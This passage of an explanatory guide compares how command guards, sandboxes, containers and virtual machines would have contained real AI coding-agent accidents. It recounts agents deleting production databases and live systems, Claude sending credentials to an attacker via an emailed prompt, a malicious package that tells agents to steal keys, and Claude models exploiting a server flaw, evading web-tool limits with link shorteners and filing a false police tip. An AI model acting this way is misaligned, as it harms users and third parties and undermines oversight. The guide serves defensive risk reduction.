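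Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete data. He wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that Railway's process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

The loss looked permanent at first, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental companies had no record of customers arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data from its own systems, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported. Railway's API now delays deletions by 48 hours, as its website already did.

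When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the facts and describes an honest mistake. dcg's defaults would probably still have missed the command, because it was a web request to Railway, not a file deletion or a Git command.

Claude Code's sandbox would have let the agent read the token, but would have asked the developer before the first connection to Railway. The developer might well have already allowed that connection for work on a system hosted there. The container and the virtual machine would have prevented the deletion, but only if the token was outside the project, where the agent couldn't find it, or if the network policy blocked Railway.

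A token limited to staging would have protected the production database under every setup. Limited access would also have prevented an accident at Amazon in December 2025. An engineer asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in a tool that tracks cloud costs. Kiro had an operator's access to the live system and deleted it to rebuild it. This took the tool offline in one Chinese region for 13 hours, according to @IT. Tech Trenches' *The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes* reports that Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and now requires a colleague's review for production access.

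### Secrets sent to an attacker

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of a prompt that had been emailed to an employee. Anthropic explains that its models and classifiers judge actions largely by what the user wants, and here the request came from the user, so nothing looked out of place. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

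dcg would have allowed this by default, while CC Safety Net could have refused if it recognised the attempt to read the credentials file.

Under Claude Code's default sandbox, the agent could have read the credentials but would have needed approval to contact the unfamiliar address. The employee who had just trusted the email would have decided whether to approve the request. Denying access to the credentials file or blocking unlisted addresses with `strictAllowlist` would have been safer.

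With their default mounts, the container and the virtual machine would both have stopped this theft, because the credentials were in the employee's home directory, which neither shares with the agent.

Attackers have used the same idea outside the laboratory. @IT describes malicious code in Nx, a tool for managing large code repositories, that instructed AI agents on developers' machines to find GitHub tokens and SSH keys and send them out. If a developer installs the package in an ordinary terminal, the malicious code can read the keys itself or start an agent without a sandbox. If the developer had installed it in a container with no keys, the code would have had much less to steal.

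### Actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on live websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms it shouldn't have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a limit on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

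Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it about two months later, a delay the police department called unacceptable.

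None of the four protections is designed for this kind of harm, which happens entirely on someone else's server. dcg checks shell commands for damage to files and repositories, and Claude Code runs its web-fetching tool outside the sandbox. A container or virtual machine can block a website, but then the agent can't use it. If the site is allowed, the network limit normally can't distinguish reading a page from submitting a form. Similarly, Cowork's proxy once let stolen files through to an approved destination.

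Practice copies of a website protect the live site only if the model can't reach it. In one case, a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably. In tests, its new safeguards blocked every reported case, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the tests are weak evidence that the safeguards would block new ones.

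Search Engine Journal reports that many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. A developer can reduce that risk by telling the agent when to stop and report a problem, but an agent may ignore even repeated instructions, as happened in the Replit case.

### Why accident reports can't give failure rates

The accident rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many accidents happened or how many agent sessions ended without one. People are more likely to write about a wiped computer than about one lost file, and they rarely report a deletion that a guard blocked. Docker and Yurukusa both collect accident stories and also offer products or tools to prevent such accidents.

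It isn't always clear whether an agent caused an accident. In October 2026, sources told a Swedish newspaper that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Both explanations may be true, since a person presumably gave the agent its access, but anyone counting agent accidents would have to decide whether to include this one.

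First reports can also exaggerate the damage. Crane published his account before Railway recovered the database, and Lemkin's agent had told him his data was gone for good. A tally based on those early reports would wrongly count both losses as permanent.

A company with complete records can still miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude broke into real systems during security tests. The search found three incidents, but it had left out some transcripts of runs with internet access, and those contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. These figures don't give developers a meaningful accident rate, because the transcripts came from tests, training and other internal work, and all four incidents happened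 in evaluations built by one partner.

Controlled tests have a known denominator, but each covers a narrow case. The 24 successes in 25 runs measure how reliably one prompt worked, not how often people fall for such emails. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers covered only clearly dangerous commands. @IT also reports figures from real use. At the severity of deleting production database rows or worse, unrequested harmful actions made up 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. None of these figures measures how often a sandbox, container or virtual machine prevents harm.

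### The cases compared

Of the four default setups, only the guard would have saved the uncommitted code, because the other three let the agent change the project freely. Outside the workspace, isolation protects more than the guard does. It would have protected the Mac's home directory whatever the command looked like, and a container or virtual machine would also have kept the cloud credentials away from Claude. For the two production databases, the permissions of the agent's credentials mattered more than where the agent ran.

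The deleted stock-options project may have been inside the workspace, where a command guard is usually most useful, but the deletion was hidden in a script. Only read-only access to the live files would have reliably prevented the loss, and recovering the project would have required a copy stored elsewhere.

| Accident | dcg | Claude Code's sandbox | Example dev container | Docker Sandboxes, direct mount | Setting that matters most |
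|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reset of uncommitted code, about January 2026 | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Whether `.git` is writable |
| 48,218 project files, September 2026 | Probably allows it | Stops it only if the live files are outside the workspace | Stops it only if the live files aren't mounted | Stops it only if the live files aren't mounted | Read-only access to the live files |
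| Mac home directory, December 2025 | Stops it | Saves most files, but perhaps not the project | Saves the host's home directory | Saves the host's home directory | Which directories are writable |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Probably allows it | Allows it if the agent needs that database | Allows it if the agent needs that database | Allows it if the agent needs that database | Separate development and production databases |
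| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Probably allows it | Asks, unless Railway is already allowed | Stops it if the token is outside the project or Railway is blocked | Stops it if the token is outside the project or Railway is blocked | The token's permissions |
| Credentials sent out in Anthropic's exercise, February 2026 | Allows it | Asks before contacting the new address | Stops it | Stops it | Whether the agent can read the credentials |
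| Actions on real websites, reported October 2026 | Allows most of them | Allows those made through the web tool | Stops them only by blocking the site | Stops them only by blocking the site | Access to live websites |

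## How much containment does a given task need?

No single setup would have stopped all the accidents above, and the most important setting differed from case to case. A developer therefore has to choose protection for each kind of task, and can make most of that choice by answering five questions.

### Five questions

A sensible starting point is the agent's built-in sandbox, turned on and tested, in a project under version control. Any further containment can then depend on the answers to the questions.

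| Question | Answer that calls for more | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Is a person watching? | Nobody, or someone who approves everything | A boundary around the whole agent, and a network list that blocks other hosts without asking |
| Does the agent read untrusted text or code? | It reads strangers' text | Hidden credentials and a short network list |
| | It runs strangers' code | A disposable virtual machine or gVisor, with no secrets inside |
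| Which credentials can it reach? | Some that the task doesn't need | Remove those and narrow the rest |
| What can be restored? | Something has no copy beyond the agent's reach | Copy it or make it read-only first, and use a command guard |
| Who else would a failure harm? | Customers, colleagues or strangers | A person's approval for each action that nobody can undo |

A person counts as watching only if they understand what the agent is doing and can stop it in time. Anthropic advises matching isolation to the user's capacity for oversight. In its usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong part of a project, but it's too slow for a bulk deletion, which can finish in under two minutes.

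Few projects are free of untrusted text. Anthropic points out that a connector, which links the agent to a service such as GitHub, can pass a security audit and still deliver a malicious README. A tool hosted on someone else's server can also change after the developer has approved it. If malicious text gets into CLAUDE.md or another file that the agent loads at startup, it can steer later sessions, so it makes sense to check those files before giving the agent more access.

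The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts API keys, SSH keys, logged-in sessions and permissions to act for a user on another service as part of an agent's blast radius, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Listing everything the agent can reach takes a few minutes and may reveal a forgotten token like the one in the PocketOS case.

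OpenAI bases Codex's default access on whether files can be restored. When Codex starts in a version-controlled folder, it recommends letting the agent write there, and it recommends read-only access in any other folder. This test is rough because version control can restore only what someone has committed.

A developer can accept a risk to their own work but not to someone else's. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. A sandbox on the user's computer wouldn't have prevented the harm, because it happened in the gym's system.

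### Four tasks

| | Supervised edits in a personal project | Overnight refactor | Stranger's pull request | Production access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching | Yes | No | Usually | Yes, for every change |
| Untrusted material | Mostly dependencies | Mostly dependencies | The whole change | Logs and customer records |
| Credentials needed | Model login | Model login | Model login | A narrow production credential |
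| Can be restored | Committed work | The original project, if the agent uses a clone | Everything, if the machine is disposable | Only what the backups cover |
| Others at risk | Rarely | If the agent can push | If the agent can approve or merge | Customers |
| Suggested protection | Built-in sandbox and guard | Container around the whole agent | Virtual machine without secrets | Read-only credential, with approval for changes |

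For supervised edits in a personal project, the built-in sandbox and a command guard are enough. The developer should also hide SSH keys and cloud credentials from the agent and commit before each large request. On a Mac this takes little setup. A container would add little protection unless the developer has stopped reading the approval prompts.

Nobody is there to answer the agent's prompts during an overnight refactor (a reorganisation of code that shouldn't change what it does). The whole agent should therefore run inside a container or virtual machine, on its own clone of the project, with no credential for pushing to the shared repository. The worst likely mistake would then lose one night of the agent's work.

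For such jobs, Codex's cloud service offers a useful model. Its setup phase can download dependencies and use secrets, but the service removes the secrets and, by default, internet access before the agent starts. A developer can do much the same locally by installing the dependencies first and then letting the agent connect only to the model's servers.

A guard can still protect the night's work inside the clone, but it has to refuse commands outright because nobody is there to approve them. The developer should add exceptions for routine cleanups such as `rm -rf build` before leaving, or the agent may be stuck until morning.

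Reviewing a stranger's pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, involves two tasks. The first is to read the change and comment on it, which doesn't require the agent to write files or use the network. Codex's read-only mode suits this, but the agent can still read files, so the developer has to hide any secrets. The second is to run the tests, which means executing the stranger's code. This belongs in a virtual machine that has no workspace mount or credentials and that the developer deletes afterwards.

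A dev container isn't a substitute for a virtual machine when the repository is untrusted. OpenAI and Anthropic both say to run an agent with full access in a dev container only when the repository is trusted. Even opening the project can be risky. The Claude Code flaw that ran an attacker's hook before the trust prompt has been fixed, but accepting the prompt still lets the project's settings take effect, so it's better to open the project inside the virtual machine from the start.

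A pull request can also contain text meant to influence the review. The agent should give its findings to the developer and have no token that can approve or merge the change.

When an agent has production access, isolating it protects the laptop but still lets valid requests through to the live system. A read-only credential that expires with the task is usually enough to investigate a fault. Production logs often contain text typed by customers, so the agent may be reading untrusted material even in a company's own system. If a fix is needed, the agent can write it and test it on a copy, and a person can then approve that exact change.

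The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Approval should work better for these actions than for everyday commands, because a person who sees two requests a week is less likely to get approval fatigue.

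### Where the published guidance agrees and disagrees

Anthropic publishes a table that matches goals to environments. The company recommends Claude Code's built-in sandbox for reducing prompts during everyday work. For unattended work, it recommends its dev container, another container or virtual machine, or the sandbox runtime that encloses the whole agent. These recommendations match the choices above for the first two tasks.

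Anthropic says the per-command sandbox alone isn't sufficient for fully unattended runs, whether the developer has switched off permission prompts or uses auto mode. But it also says that a boundary around the whole agent is required when prompts are off and only an extra defence in auto mode. These two statements are hard to reconcile, but the first, stricter one seems right because auto mode misses so many overeager actions.

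The table has no row for running a stranger's code or for tasks with production access. It sorts tasks mainly by supervision and convenience, so a developer who follows it still has to consider credentials and backups.

OpenAI's advice on unattended work is looser. *Non-interactive mode* says that `codex exec`, the command for running Codex from a script, uses a read-only operating-system sandbox by default. Developers can allow edits in the workspace, but it recommends saving full access for a controlled environment such as a container. An overnight refactor could therefore run directly on a laptop, protected only by the operating-system sandbox.

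Part of the disagreement comes from what each sandbox covers. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox covers its built-in file operations as well as the commands it starts, while Claude Code's covers only commands. Codex also turns the network off by default. OpenAI's advice is therefore reasonable for a Codex job that uses no MCP servers, but Anthropic's is safer for a job that does, because those servers have separate controls.

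Developers should check old automation scripts for `codex exec --full-auto`. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that scripts calling this command now fail because Codex has removed the `--full-auto` option. The replacement sets the sandbox mode and approval policy separately, which at least makes the choice visible.

Some public bodies are stricter than both companies. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, a standard from the courts service for England and Wales, requires a dev container for every coding agent, even when the work is supervised. The container must start without any Linux capabilities, and developers may add back only those they need. They must not mount the home directory. HMCTS only recommends blocking unnecessary websites, but for private code this seems more important than the mandatory rules, because a malicious package can steal the code from a container with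 unrestricted network access.

A single rule for everyone is easier to check, and a courts service has good reason to be cautious. For a personal project, a compulsory container would mostly add work.

The NCSC's interim advice, published in August 2026, is that agents should always run in sandboxes, according to the news site DIGIT. For particularly high-risk activities, the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment with the tools and information already downloaded. It also warns against relying solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A built-in sandbox alone would probably not satisfy that advice for high-risk work, though it could for supervised edits.

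Sources disagree most about production systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier, and that they are more productive as a result.

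Anthropic sells the agent, but it also has security engineers who can limit the damage. The agencies write for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, where a failure could harm many people. A company that has never practised restoring its database should follow the agencies' advice.

### Why a guard and a sandbox work well together

This example uses invented numbers to show what each protection contributes. Suppose an agent issues five destructive commands in a year. Four would delete something inside the workspace and lose three hours of work each. The fifth would delete something outside it and lose 100 hours. The guard has an 80% chance of catching each command, while the sandbox always stops the fifth but none of the others.

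| Protection | Expected loss in a year | With frequent commits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 112 hours | 101 hours |
| Guard only | 22.4 hours | 20.2 hours |
| Sandbox only | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Both | 2.4 hours | 0.2 hours |

Without protection, the loss is four times three hours plus 100 hours, or 112 hours. The guard alone reduces that to a fifth, or 22.4 hours. The sandbox alone prevents the 100-hour loss but leaves the other 12 hours, which adding the guard reduces to 2.4.

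On average, the guard stops four commands out of five and the sandbox stops only one, but the sandbox saves more time because it stops the command that would lose the developer 100 hours. The two also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. With the guard alone, the developer would still lose those 100 hours in one year out of five.

Now suppose the developer commits so often that each loss inside the workspace takes up only 15 minutes. The four losses together take up one hour, as the last column shows. Adding a guard to the sandbox then saves 48 minutes a year instead of 9.6 hours. Unnecessary refusals could easily waste more time than that. Roy's permission rules refused 64 commands in seven weeks. At a minute each, refusals at that rate would use up the year's saving in less than six weeks.

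That's a good reason to choose a guard that allows routine cleanups, but a guard is still useful to someone who commits often. It can stop a forced push, or the deletion of files that Git doesn't track, which commits wouldn't recover.

The example assumes that the guard is equally likely to catch minor and serious mistakes, but it can miss large deletions inside scripts.

The calculation doesn't apply to a deliberate attacker, because it treats harmful commands as accidents that arrive at a fixed rate. An attacker can choose a kind of command that the guard doesn't detect, and can try repeatedly. Even if each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting past the guard, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. If the guard's rules are fixed, a form of command that gets through once will normally get through again.

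An attacker may also want to steal a secret more than delete a file, and restoring an earlier commit can't undo a leak. Even the sandbox, which had a perfect record in the example, fails if the attacker can send the secret to an allowed host. For hostile code, listing what the code could read and where it could send that data is more useful than calculating an average loss.

### Layering in practice

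Su and Wen (2026) combine the two kinds of protection in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*. They trained a model to act by running shell commands, many of which would inevitably be wrong. Their harness runs each command under Landlock, which limits writes to the task's directory and reads to that directory and a fixed set of system directories. A separate network namespace blocks outside connections, and a timer stops any command still running after ten seconds.

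A text filter first rejects commands that match patterns for recursive deletion or for a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the computer runs out of resources. Su and Wen explain that such commands would be destructive even within the permitted directory. A fork bomb, for instance, does its damage without touching any files.

Su and Wen don't report how often the filter rejected a command or what happened without it, so the harness illustrates the design but doesn't show how well it works. Its limits on reading are still worth copying, because a coding agent that could read only its project and the system's tools couldn't read a forgotten key elsewhere on the disk.

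For its own developers, OpenAI (2026) runs Codex in a sandbox and uses rules that check the text of commands. Some rules let common harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval. Others can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. The rules matter most for commands that run outside the sandbox, because nothing else would limit their effects.

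### Cheap measures that change the answer

Some measures take little effort and can make a stronger boundary unnecessary, the simplest being frequent commits. Commits don't include files that Git ignores, such as a local database or a `.env` file, so those need a separate backup. The developer should also push to a server that refuses forced pushes, in case the agent damages the local history.

A separate worktree, a second working directory attached to the same repository, keeps the agent's edits away from the developer's. This command creates one on a new branch:

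```bash
git worktree add ../shop-agent -b agent-refactor
```

If the agent then resets or deletes files in `shop-agent`, uncommitted work in the original directory survives, provided the agent stays in its own directory. But the two directories share their history and hooks, so a worktree protects less than a clone. Codex's default sandbox keeps the shared Git directory read-only even when the agent works in a worktree, so the agent needs approval to commit there. In a container, Git won't work in the worktree unless the developer also mounts the original repository's Git directory, so a clone is usually simpler.

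Off-machine backups cover what Git doesn't. They should keep old versions, because a service that only mirrors the disk will also copy deletions. The agent must not have credentials that allow it to delete the backups. It's worth restoring a few files as a test before giving an agent more freedom, since an untested backup may be months old or incomplete.

Short-lived, limited credentials reduce the harm that backups can't undo. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete and cover only the resources and operations the job needs. A thief who steals such a token has less time to use it and can do less damage with it. NVIDIA advises injecting secrets without sharing them with the agent, as Docker's proxy does. It also recommends managing a sandbox's lifecycle so that code and secrets don't build up inside, which a developer can do by deleting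 the sandbox after each task.

With these measures, an ordinary container may be enough for an overnight refactor on a clone. They matter even with a virtual machine, because without them a writable mount could expose the only copy of the work.

### Enforcing a choice across an organisation

An organisation can't rely on every developer to answer the five questions carefully. According to Anthropic, the built-in sandbox is the only form of isolation that Claude Code can enforce by itself. Administrators turn it on through managed settings, which can also stop developers from loosening it.

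A dev container in the project's repository is optional, because Claude Code also runs outside it. Anthropic tells organisations that want to require a container or virtual machine to block Claude Code from running anywhere else, using device management or lists of permitted software. Anthropic considers the protection that is easiest to enforce insufficient for unattended work, so a company that allows such work has to control the developers' computers as well as the agent's settings.

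Codex separates defaults, which users can change, from requirements, which they can't. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, if a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. Requirements can cover sandbox modes, approval policies, MCP servers and managed hooks, so a company could presumably make a command guard compulsory. Internally, OpenAI permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes, which rules out full access.

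That rule can prevent stronger isolation. Some containers block the kernel features that Codex's sandbox needs, and OpenAI then suggests relying on the container and running Codex with full access inside it. A company that bans full access everywhere would rule out this setup. It could instead set different requirements for containers, or configure them so that Codex's sandbox works inside them.

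Organisations also have to decide how long an approval lasts. OpenAI lets its developers approve a type of action for a whole session, while NVIDIA says approving an action once and then letting it run many times isn't an adequate control. Session approvals are reasonable for harmless commands such as listing pull requests. NVIDIA is right about deletions and production changes, because the next command may have a different target.

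Limits set on the server hold even if a developer installs an unapproved agent or switches off the sandbox. For example, a Git server can refuse forced pushes to the main branch, and a database account can lack permission to delete tables. For shared systems, these limits should come before any rule about laptops.

Logs can show whether the policy suits people's work. OpenAI records approval decisions and network blocks, partly to find where its rules need adjusting. If the same rule keeps blocking one team, an administrator can add a narrow exception before its developers start looking for a way around the sandbox. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to their logs.
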